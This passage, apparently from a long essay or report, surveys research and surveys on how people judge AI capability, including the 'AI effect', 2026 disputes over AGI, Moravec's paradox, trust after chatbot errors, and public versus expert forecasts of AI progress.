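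Hofstadter later lost confidence in his other examples too. In a 2023 interview, quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he described "unreachable goals" falling one after another: chess, Go, translation, answering difficult questions and even writing poetry. He had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. Now he thought they might soon be far more intelligent than people, and that the mind might be less mysterious than he had believed.

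Doug Hofstadter had argued for decades that a self arises from a system that loops back on itself. Although he believed that language models send signals in only one direction, he did not conclude that they couldn't think, and he called himself naive for having assumed that deep thinking required loops. In Amy Jo Kim's interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he explained that he had long thought symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world. Chatbots still made absurd mistakes, such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd (4 is one of them). But their words tracked the world well enough that he felt he had to credit them with meaning, and so with ideas and some degree of thinking.

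All of these people were experts or, in Kasparov's case, a champion with unusual experience with the machine. Their reactions show the arguments people make when a machine succeeds, but not how common each reaction is among the public.

### Valuing what machines lack

In *The Second Self*, Sherry Turkle described how children in the early 1980s compared themselves with computers. Earlier generations had compared people with animals and concluded that people were special because they could reason. The children she met had toys that could spell and play games, so they said that people were special because they had feelings. One twelve-year-old boy expected computers to become as smart as people and do many of the jobs. He thought people would still run the restaurants, taste the food, love one another and go to church.

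Four decades later, Santoro and Monin tested this idea in five studies with 5,111 people. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they began by listing 20 human attributes. Ten were abilities they thought people share with AI, including language, logic, memory and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as beliefs, a sense of humour, morality, love and relationships. They asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were on each one. People rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

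In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential.

One further experiment tested whether the effect came from treating any non-human thing as if it were a person, and another tested whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last experiment, mentioning progress in AI was enough to produce the effect. The effect may still be small, because an experiment with 400 people in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting a shift in opinion as slight as a fifth of a standard deviation.

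Santoro and Monin also expected people who read about AI to rate the attributes that humans share with it as less essential to being human, but these people considered logic and language just as essential as before. The study therefore supports the idea that people come to value other traits more, but not that they stop valuing an ability once machines have it. It also doesn't measure how people define intelligence, since someone can think love is essential to being human without thinking it is part of intelligence.

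Santoro and Monin interpreted the effect as a response to a threat. People define their own group by contrast with others, so they stress whatever sets them apart from a new rival. The effect could also arise without people feeling threatened, because comparisons draw attention to differences. Someone who has just read about a machine that uses logic has a reason to single out love, while someone who has read about trees, which have neither logic nor love, does not.

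In their summary for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin say that they ran the studies in the months before ChatGPT, and they ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened. Later studies give mixed answers, although none of the following ones repeats the experiment with trees:

- Oliver Jacobs, Farid Pazhoohi and Alan Kingstone showed 133 people examples of ChatGPT answering hard questions. As the developmental psychologist pilyoung, in *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, summarises it, people then rated their own minds as more capable of acting and feeling, but human minds in general as less unique.
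- *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines seem to have social and emotional skills, people can come to see real human employees as less human. When a machine could do things that no human can, people contrasted the two and this effect weakened.
- Esade's *The invisible shift* describes research by Adam Waytz in which science and engineering students who read about AI taking jobs were more likely to stress creativity on their résumés.
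- *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) uses two analyses of large text collections to argue that people increasingly describe AI itself as creative. This is the opposite of the AI effect, although the researchers call the evidence suggestive and say that marketing could be behind it.

### Art with an AI label

In 2026, creativity was the ability on which Americans were most likely to rate humans above AI, and people seem to judge it by who made the work. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,708 people, who were shown the same artworks with different labels. People liked a work less when it was labeled as made by AI, because they thought it less creative and so felt less awe. The bias was stronger among those who believed that only humans can be creative.

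Millet and colleagues argue that people rate AI art lower to protect the belief that creativity belongs to humans. Their last result fits this explanation, but we would also expect it if people had no wish to protect that belief. Anyone who sincerely thinks machines can't be creative should rate a picture as less creative on learning that a machine made it.

*Beyond ethics and aesthetics* offers another explanation, that people judge art partly by the effort, intention and skill they imagine went into it. For example, in 1937 a leading expert praised *The Supper at Emmaus* as one of Vermeer's finest paintings, but its reputation collapsed in 1945, when Han van Meegeren confessed to having painted it. Viewers thought less of the same picture because they had learned that the history they admired was false, not because they were defending humans against machines.

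The label experiments therefore show that people don't judge art by its appearance alone. But viewers may have cared about the artist's effort all along, so the results don't establish that people change the standard whenever a machine reaches it.

### Was the standard there beforehand?

The AI effect has two plausible explanations. People may change their standard for intelligence to protect human status, or they may learn that a task never needed general intelligence. In both cases the person says "that isn't real intelligence", so the explanations are hard to tell apart afterwards. One way to distinguish them is to check whether the person had stated the standard before a machine met it.

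Searle does well on this test. His Chinese room argument dates from 1980, so he didn't invent it in response to Deep Blue. Hofstadter also does well. He named music and literature in 1996, long before machines could produce much of either, and he kept to his theory of meaning when chatbots began to satisfy it. The objection to the Turing test does well too. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* suggests that GPT-4.5 has now passed the Turing test, at least in its original form, by successfully posing as a human, but notes that the test's validity is in question. Critics were already questioning its validity decades ago. Block, for example, did so by imagining a machine that looks up every reply.

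Stating a standard early doesn't make it a good one. Gelernter wrote in 1997 that computers would never have minds "no matter what amazing feats they perform". His position is consistent, but no achievement could count against it, so it belongs to the debate about consciousness and can't be used to judge ability. A standard also has to be clear enough for someone else to check. If it is meant to mark *human-level* intelligence, most humans should be able to meet it.

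The test also applies to people who say machines have succeeded, since they can choose an easy standard after seeing the results, just as doubters can choose a hard one.

### The 2026 dispute over general intelligence

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 commentary in Nature by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, argued that AI already had general intelligence. The philosophy site Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion, which they call straightforward once people drop some confusions and human-centred biases. They accused doubters of the AI effect without using the term. In a passage quoted in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), they call hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" a dogma and not a scientific theory.

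Erika Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, reports that researchers set out three levels of evidence for general intelligence. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy, and the next is expert performance, such as a gold medal at an olympiad and PhD-level work in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. The researchers judged that the best language models had reached the first two levels, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third, because few humans reach it.

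Turing proposed the conversation standard in 1950, before machines could meet it. But AI systems had already performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, months before Chen and colleagues listed it. Their expert standard may be reasonable, but the models' success at it doesn't confirm a prediction. The third level is more interesting here because they named it before AI systems proved several famous conjectures later in 2026.

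The argument resumed in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI had arrived, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that it had. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Without a definition, nobody can show that either claim is wrong. Brockman could have used OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

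These are some of the standards that people have brought into the dispute:

| Standard | Who set it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation that judges can't tell from a human's | Turing, 1950 | Met in 2025 |
| Olympiad gold and PhD-level work in several fields | Chen and colleagues, February 2026 | Already met when they set it |
| Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Chen and colleagues, February 2026 | AI has since proved famous conjectures |
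| At least eight of ten agreed tasks | Marcus and Brundage, late 2024 | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Learning from experience, better memory and consistent reasoning | Demis Hassabis, April 2026 | Not yet, in his view |

The fourth example is the cleanest. It is a bet between the psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who expects fast progress. They agreed on ten tasks and a panel of judges. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if AI can do fewer than eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it can do eight or more. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he is at least about 91% sure of winning. The bet's weakness is that the tasks include writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making a Nobel-level discovery, which almost no human can do, so AI could fail them and still match most people.

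The non-profit ARC Prize also set its terms in advance. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to work out the goal. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own connecting software and 62.7% with the standard version. AGI Society explains that OpenAI's version lets the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize has cautioned that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because its puzzles are far tidier than the world. This caution would seem to change the standard only to someone who expected the benchmark to settle whether a system is AGI.

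Other objections are harder to check. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports that Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a field, says Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself and lacks a creative spark, which nobody has said how to measure. Another pioneer, Joscha Bach, says that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data. This objection dates back to at least 2019, when François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defined intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills.

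Musser also thinks that researchers used to redefine intelligence after each advance to exclude machines, while AI companies are now trying to remove the distinction. Meanwhile, many people have started using "AGI" to mean a system that surpasses humans, or one that is conscious. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, objects that the breadth of a system's abilities is separate from how good it is at each, and that if AGI means being better than the best human at everything, then no human has general intelligence.

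The definition of "superintelligence" is just as unsettled. After the Riemann hypothesis was resolved in November, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that AI still couldn't drive a car everywhere, which a teenager learns to do in about 20 hours. One reader answered that the teenager also had 17 years of earlier training. LeCun's example is clear and checkable, but it is better evidence that AI's abilities are uneven than that AI lacks intelligence.

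People can also change their forecast while keeping their standard fixed. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, still says that AI lacks some essential abilities, but he now expects AGI sooner. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Someone who was raising the standard to protect human status would be more likely to push the date back.

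### What this means for expectations

People who change the standard for intelligence to protect human status will learn little from each machine success. They will discount it, pick another ability that they expect machines to lack, and be surprised again. Their doubts will probably be strongest about the abilities people are proudest of, whether or not those are hard for a machine.

People who conclude that a task never needed general intelligence have a good reason to expect more from AI. If they were wrong about arithmetic, chess and conversation, they should be less sure that the next task needs a human mind. Many people accept that they were wrong about chess but still trust the same intuition about novels or scientific theories. Gelernter, by contrast, thought computers could probably imitate any human behaviour eventually, although he was certain that they would never have minds.

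The argument that a task never needed general intelligence is weaker now than it was in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess, so its victory showed that the game can be won without general intelligence. A single system can now write software, discuss a novel, draft a contract and check a proof. Each of these tasks might still be possible without general intelligence, but doing all of them is close to what "general" means.

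Most Americans in YouGov's July 2026 poll already rated AI's thinking at least equal to the average person's, so the public doesn't seem to have moved the standard for intelligence beyond AI's reach. People can also value human traits more highly without expecting less of AI. The boy in Turkle's book thought love and family would remain human, and also expected computers to be as smart as people.

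## How people judge what AI will find hard

Teachers who see a pupil solve quadratic equations rarely check whether she can add, because they assume that anyone who can do a hard task can do the easier ones that lead up to it. If she then fails at simple addition, they wonder whether she copied the solutions. Both inferences are usually correct for people. Charles Spearman found in 1904 that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and most children learn skills in roughly the same order.

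People often reason about machines the way they reason about each other. This assumes that ability is a single quantity, so that success at one task predicts success at the rest, and that the same tasks are hard for machines and people.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports evidence that people assume ability is a single quantity. Participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be closely correlated, and they kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) calls this tendency a "general intelligence bias". YouGov's July 2026 poll, *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, shows a similar pattern. AI's lead as a thinker was largest over toddlers, smaller over school pupils and smallest over professors, as if respondents had placed AI at one point on a scale that children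 move up as they grow.

### Moravec's paradox

Early results in AI and robotics cast doubt on the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for machines. By 1959 Samuel's checkers program could beat him. Twenty years later, the Stanford Cart, a robot that Hans Moravec had worked on as a student, took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs. Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives the example that people struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at locating the cats until the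 2010s.

Moravec explained the paradox by evolution:

1. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve seeing and moving, but perhaps less than 100,000 years to improve abstract reasoning.
2. The old skills now work so well that people use them without effort and don't notice how complicated they are.
3. Reasoning feels hard because brains are new to it, and the problems themselves may be fairly simple.
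4. So the skills that feel effortless should be the hardest ones to build into a machine.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects both the paradox and this explanation. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, he argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox, that it can't predict which problems will be easy for AI, and that it mostly describes what AI researchers think is worth working on. This selection could create a false pattern. Telling a dark photograph from a bright one is easy for people and machines, and predicting earthquakes is hard for both. Neither case is surprising, so people remember tasks on which the two differ, such as recognizing cats and multiplying numbers. A proper test would need a list of tasks chosen by someone who didn't know how machines did on them.

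The evolutionary explanation also doesn't fit some of the order in which AI has gained skills. Animals could see long before anyone did algebra, yet programs matched people at naming the objects in a standard set of photographs around 2015 and didn't reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad until 2025. The amount of training data may be a better guide, since developers had millions of labelled photographs and trillions of words but very little data on what hands do. That would also explain why robots are behind. Erdil's weaker claim, that difficulty for people is at best weakly related to difficulty for AI, doesn't depend on evolution, and it is enough to make human difficulty an unreliable guide to what AI will find hard.

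### Mistakes that experts make too

Mitchell argued in 2021 that several fallacies help explain why AI research has swung between excitement and disappointment. One is to assume that a machine's impressive performance in a narrow area brings the field much closer to general intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

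Mitchell's examples were Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and the language model GPT-3, all of which people had called steps towards something bigger. Five years later, she looks right about Deep Blue and Watson and wrong about GPT-3. Deep Blue's chess methods were of little use for anything else. GPT-3 could already translate, answer questions and write simple code without separate training for each, and developers got from there to current chatbots mainly by adding data, computing power and further training. An impressive result can therefore be a real step, and the test is whether the same method works on tasks its makers didn't design it for.

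Mitchell's other relevant fallacy is assuming that the same things are easy or hard for machines as for people. Herbert Simon thought that everything interesting in the mind takes longer than the tenth of a second a person needs to recognise their mother. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that anything a typical person can do with less than a second of thought could probably be automated then or soon afterwards. He was roughly right about recognising faces and transcribing speech. But people can find keys in a bag by touch with hardly a thought, and robots are still poor at this. Some of Mitchell's own examples have also dated, including holding a conversation, which she listed among the hardest challenges for machines.

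She also warned that the names of tests mislead people. When programs beat the human score on a test with "reading comprehension" in its title, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. A person who scores well on such a test can read, but the programs had often learned statistical shortcuts that worked only on that test.

### What people infer from a machine's answers

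In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked again to see how their estimates changed. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

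For most pairs of questions that the researchers picked at random, seeing the answer to one didn't change what people expected on the other. People generalised within a field and to related fields, but not between distant ones such as television comedy and arithmetic. The researchers therefore looked for pairs that would change people's minds, and trained a small model to predict when this would happen. It predicted that people would revise their expectations 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. It also predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would barely affect what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong one often would. A teacher reasons similarly in doubting that a pupil who can't add could do harder maths.

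Vafa and colleagues then compared what people would expect of eight language models with what the models got right. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 came last with a score of 0.379, and a much smaller and weaker model came first with 0.392. The differences are small and the models are now old, but the reason for the result still applies. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at beginners' calculus. A user who sees the second model solve an advanced problem may give it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, and it will get 200 out of 300 right. The user gives the first model only the arithmetic, and it gets 100 out of 100. The second model gives more right answers, but it also gives 100 wrong ones that the user didn't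 expect.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for machines. They measured the difficulty of 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests by the share of adults who got each one wrong. In August 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and it failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard.

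In one experiment, 911 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving particular problems, and 222 others estimated the chance for a randomly chosen person. The average estimate fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest for ChatGPT, and from 85% to 30% for a person. People thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than humans but struggled with the same problems. As a result, they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

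Dreyfuss and Raux describe this by assuming that people judge a task's difficulty for AI as a mixture:

$$\text{perceived difficulty}=\lambda\,\delta_H+(1-\lambda)\,\delta_A$$

δ with an *H* is the difficulty for humans, δ with an *A* is the true difficulty for AI, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far people project their own difficulties onto AI. At λ = 0 they judge the difficulty for AI correctly, and at λ = 1 they assume it is the same as the difficulty for humans.

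Before seeing any results, it is understandable to expect an AI to make more mistakes on harder problems, but it would be a more serious error to keep expecting this after seeing otherwise. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore also let people learn from experience. Participants gave 60 problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI and saw whether each answer was right. Humans solved 78% of the problems that people find easy and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who should do ten more problems of each type. The best plan is to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI, which yields 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI and 10.1 for giving everything to humans.

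When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants gave it all the work and 55% split the work correctly. When the researchers described it as a black box, 15% gave it all the work and 73% split the work correctly. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the effect sizes are uncertain, but the comparison suggests that people project less onto a machine when it seems less like a person.

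### What one silly mistake does to trust

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested their idea on Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed parents some of its answers, which were equally useless, though some seemed sillier than others. In their hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. A person might mistakenly explain where to install the seat, but wouldn't answer with the best baby food. Parents' estimates of the chatbot's performance fell 80% more after the sillier mistakes than after the more reasonable ones. When offered a link to either the chatbot or some articles, 39% of parents who had seen the sillier mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen the more reasonable ones.

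An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. A mother thinks that the chatbot is either good, with 95% of its answers helpful, or mediocre, with 75% helpful. She is 80% sure that it is good, so the odds are 4 to 1, and she expects about 91% of its answers to help. Then she gets the answer about baby food. She should update her odds like this:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\text{chance of this mistake if the chatbot is good}}{\text{chance of this mistake if it is mediocre}}$$

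If a good chatbot errs 5% of the time and a mediocre one 25%, and silly mistakes make up the same share of errors for both, then the good one is one fifth as likely to make a silly mistake. A user who sees one should lower her odds that the chatbot is good from 4 to 0.8, and should now expect 84% of its answers to be correct.

But she judges the mistake as if a person had made it. A competent adviser might give such an answer once in 1,000 times, and a careless one once in 50, so the fraction is one twentieth. Her odds fall to 0.2, and she expects only 78% of the answers to help. Her trust has dropped 13 points when it should have dropped 7. To regain it, she would need 13 helpful answers in a row instead of 7, and she will never see them if she gives up on the chatbot. In Colloquy's *Pitfalls of Anthropomorphism*, Raux says about 95% of the real chatbot's answers were helpful, so giving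 up after one silly answer would usually have been a mistake.

The example assumes that silly mistakes are a poor guide to a chatbot's overall quality. If weak chatbots make a much larger share of silly mistakes than strong ones do, she is right to react strongly.

### Later experiments

A newer experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), didn't find the expected penalty for silly mistakes. In it, 577 Americans watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, knowing they would get 50 cents if it succeeded.

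People who had seen one mistake bid 27 cents, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. But mistakes on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than mistakes on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people can cope with an odd pattern of mistakes if it is easy to spot, much as they accept that a calculator can't hold a conversation. Participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty and then got a summary, which must have helped them spot the pattern.

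The result contradicts Dreyfuss and Raux less than it seems to. In their experiment, a failure on an easy problem lowered expectations by roughly 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. A drop of 5 points in the chance of winning 50 cents is worth 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues designed their study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so they could easily have missed an effect that small. The penalty for silly mistakes is probably real but modest when people see many results at once. It may be larger when an AI gets someone's first few questions wrong.

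People can also trust AI too much on hard problems. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025) reports a pilot study in which users overestimated how often AI's answers were right. The gap grew as the problems got harder, from 9.5 points on the first problem to 12.8 on the second and 21.5 on the third. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expected too little of AI on hard problems, but their participants made their predictions before seeing any answers. People probably trust AI more after reading a fluent answer they can't check than when predicting how well it will do.

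Researchers often call AI's abilities "jagged" because a system can do one task very well and fail at another that looks much the same. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 made management consultants faster and better at a range of tasks, but 19 percentage points less likely to solve a problem the researchers had chosen to be beyond its abilities. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system can be very good on average and still hard to use well, because users can't see where its weak spots are. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes this unevenness to missing abilities, such as noticing one's own repeated failures and trying something else. People who solve a hard problem normally have these abilities, so observers assume the machine does too.

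In some fields, how hard a task is for people still helps predict how hard it will be for AI. The research organisation METR found in 2025 that the longer a software task takes a skilled person, the less often AI systems complete it. A programmer who expects AI to do better on a ten-minute fix than on a week's project is usually right.

### Which jobs people expect AI to do well

When people compare very different tasks, they don't seem to rank them by how hard humans find them. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,122 American adults how capable AI was at ten tasks compared with people who do them professionally, and how capable it would be at 22 tasks in ten years. These are some of the answers from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025):

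| Task | AI better now | AI better in ten years | AI worse in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 57% | 14% |
| Predicting weather patterns | not asked | 48% | 17% |
| Creating software | 29% | 44% | 19% |
| Predicting stock-market trends | not asked | 41% | 18% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 34% | 27% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 32% | 32% |
| Writing news articles | 17% | 27% | 35% |
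| Performing surgery | not asked | 25% | 42% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 23% | 42% |
| Writing novels | not asked | 20% | 45% |
| Judging court cases | not asked | 17% | 54% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 16% | 51% |
| Writing stand-up comedy | not asked | 13% | 54% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | not asked | 13% | 58% |

Americans expect AI to do much better at software and translation than at driving, though most people can drive and few can write software or translate a contract. Their expectations seem to depend more on how human a task seems than on how hard people find it. Expectations are low for therapists and judges, the jobs that Dreksler's respondents were most likely to say required subjective experience. It seems that within one field, such as school mathematics, people assume that AI struggles where they do, while across fields they expect it to do well at calculation and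 badly at anything that seems to need feeling or conscience.

The top of the list matches what AI could do by late 2026 fairly well. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading European weather forecasting system on about 90% of the measures its developers tested, and AI systems now do much professional programming. The exception is the stock market. It involves a lot of numbers, but being good with numbers doesn't help much because traders act on any pattern they find until it disappears.

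Scientific research probably should have been ranked higher, at least for mathematics, because AI systems have now proved conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. This does not apply to research that needs a laboratory.

The middle of the list is the least accurate part. About as many people expected AI to beat surgeons (25%) as to beat journalists (27%), and fewer expected it to beat novelists. AI systems have written passable news stories for years. No machine operates on living patients by itself, although in 2025 a robot at Johns Hopkins University did the main steps of a gallbladder removal on tissue from dead pigs. Driverless taxis work well, but only in some areas. The public seems to give too little weight to whether a job happens on a screen or in the physical world. That distinction is the part of Moravec's paradox that has held up best.

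Tasks at the bottom of the list are hard to score, but AI has done better on parts of them than the public expected. Danica Dillion and colleagues found in 2025 that Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice as slightly more trustworthy and thoughtful than that of The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Michael Heinz and colleagues tested a therapy chatbot on 210 adults the same year. Symptoms of depression fell by about half over four weeks among those who used it, far more than among those on a waiting list. Neither result shows that AI is better than a professional, because readers can like bad advice and a waiting list is much easier to outperform than a therapist.

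Expectations also change slowly. In June 2023, YouGov had asked the same question about ten years ahead. The share expecting AI to do better than people was 55% for translation, 46% for weather, 43% for software and 16% for both therapy and ethical decisions. After two years of fast progress in AI, none of these shares had moved by more than three points. YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems* reports that in spring 2026, 50% still expected AI to be worse than human therapists in a decade. Views of current AI have shifted a little more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that since 2023 the share who think AI drives worse than people had fallen by seven points, and the share who think it gives worse medical advice had fallen by five. Most of these people now thought AI was about as good as people, and few thought it was better.

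People are most doubtful that AI can do the work they know best. In June 2026, according to YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30*, 49% of American workers said that AI definitely couldn't do their own job as well as they could, but only 23% said the same about most other people's jobs. They can't all be right, since each worker's job is among the jobs that other workers were judging. Some of this may be pride, but people also know the awkward details of their own work, such as which customer needs a phone call, and see only the outline of everyone else's. If so, they are underestimating how hard other people's jobs are for AI, as early AI researchers underestimated walking.

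### When AI seems like magic

People can be keen to use AI without thinking that it is especially good. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were generally more open to using it. The studies measured knowledge with quizzes, or with national figures on AI skills and education when comparing 27 countries. Among university students, for example, those with lower scores were more willing to use AI for their assignments. In four small polls, however, between 64% and 74% of people guessed that those who know more about AI want to use it more. All 36 executives at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more.

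People with lower AI literacy scores rated AI as less capable and less ethical than people with higher scores did, and feared it more. But they were more likely to see it as magical and feel awe at it, especially when it did something that seems to require a human trait. Tully and colleagues give the example of predicting how funny a joke is. Someone who doesn't know how a program does this may think it has a sense of humour, and be more amazed than someone who knows that it matches patterns in other jokes.

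If this explanation is right, the link should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human traits. In the last study it reversed for such tasks, and people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it. Most of the evidence is correlational, because the researchers measured what people knew and didn't teach them anything. It is unclear whether a course on how AI works would make anyone less keen to use it.

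Surveys of how many people use AI, or want to, are therefore a poor guide to what people expect it to achieve. Using AI may not by itself make those expectations more accurate, since regular users in Mishra's data could explain how a chatbot produces its answers no better than anyone else. Someone who thinks a chatbot has a sense of humour will tend to expect it to have the abilities that accompany humour in a person, such as noticing when a friend is upset.

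## How fast the public expects AI to progress, compared with experts

Surveys differ on whether the public expects AI to progress faster or slower than experts do. In three surveys between 2017 and 2023, ordinary people expected advanced AI very soon. The computer scientist Toby Walsh compared non-experts with AI researchers, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (reported in *High-level machine intelligence*), and the AIMS survey asked Americans about AGI in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a panel in April and May, reports that the public expects slower progress than experts do.

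| Survey | What people put a date on | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh, 2017 | High-level machine intelligence | 2039 | 2061 |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | Machines better than the median person at almost all tasks that matter to the economy | 2026 | 2061, from a separate survey |
| AIMS, 2023 | AGI, with no definition | 2025 | not asked |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 80% success on software tasks that take a person eight hours | 2037 | 2030 |

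The AIMS date comes from a median answer of two years. The other dates are the years by which each group thought there was an even chance.

### The older surveys

Walsh asked both groups the same question, so differences in definition can't explain the 22-year gap between them. But his non-experts were readers of a news article about AI who chose to fill in a survey, and they may well be more excited about AI than most people. Walsh concluded that the public's expectations might need dampening.

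Zhang and Dafoe had a representative sample, but they took the expert date from a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang and Dafoe asked only when machines would do almost all tasks better than the median person.

The 35-year gap between the public's forecast and the experts' could come from differences in how the questions defined AI. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that the definitions mattered little, because the gap seemed too large for them to explain and because another sample had also given early dates in a 2017 pilot study. But the pilot asked about computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", an easier standard than Grace's, so it can't show what the public would have said about hers. The size of the gap isn't good evidence either, because a change of wording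 moved the experts' forecast by even more. The researchers Grace surveyed gave 2061 for machines that beat people at every task but about 2138, 77 years later, for machines that beat people at every occupation, although an occupation is only a collection of tasks.

Some of the public's answers may also have come from people with no opinion. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. These figures imply that its chance of arriving in a given decade, if it hasn't already, falls from 54% in the first decade to about 35% in the second and about 26% in each of the next three. It would be odd to expect the highest chance in the first decade, when the technology is weakest. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found in 1999 that people often say "50%" when they have no idea how likely something is. If many respondents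 did this for the first date and then raised the figure for later ones, their answers would have been much the same whatever dates the survey had used. Zhang and Dafoe could have checked this by giving half the sample different dates.

The respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering, of whom there were only 195, were a little more cautious, giving 50% by 2028 and 73% by 2068. Their answers were still far closer to the rest of the public's than to those of the researchers Grace surveyed.

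The AIMS survey ran a few months after ChatGPT came out and didn't define AGI, so respondents impressed by a chatbot that could talk about anything might have thought it was nearly AGI. The median respondent also expected sentient AI within five years. A year later, Dreksler's team surveyed a different sample and first explained what it meant by subjective experience. The median member of the public gave only a 30% chance that AI would have it by 2034.

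### What a time horizon measures

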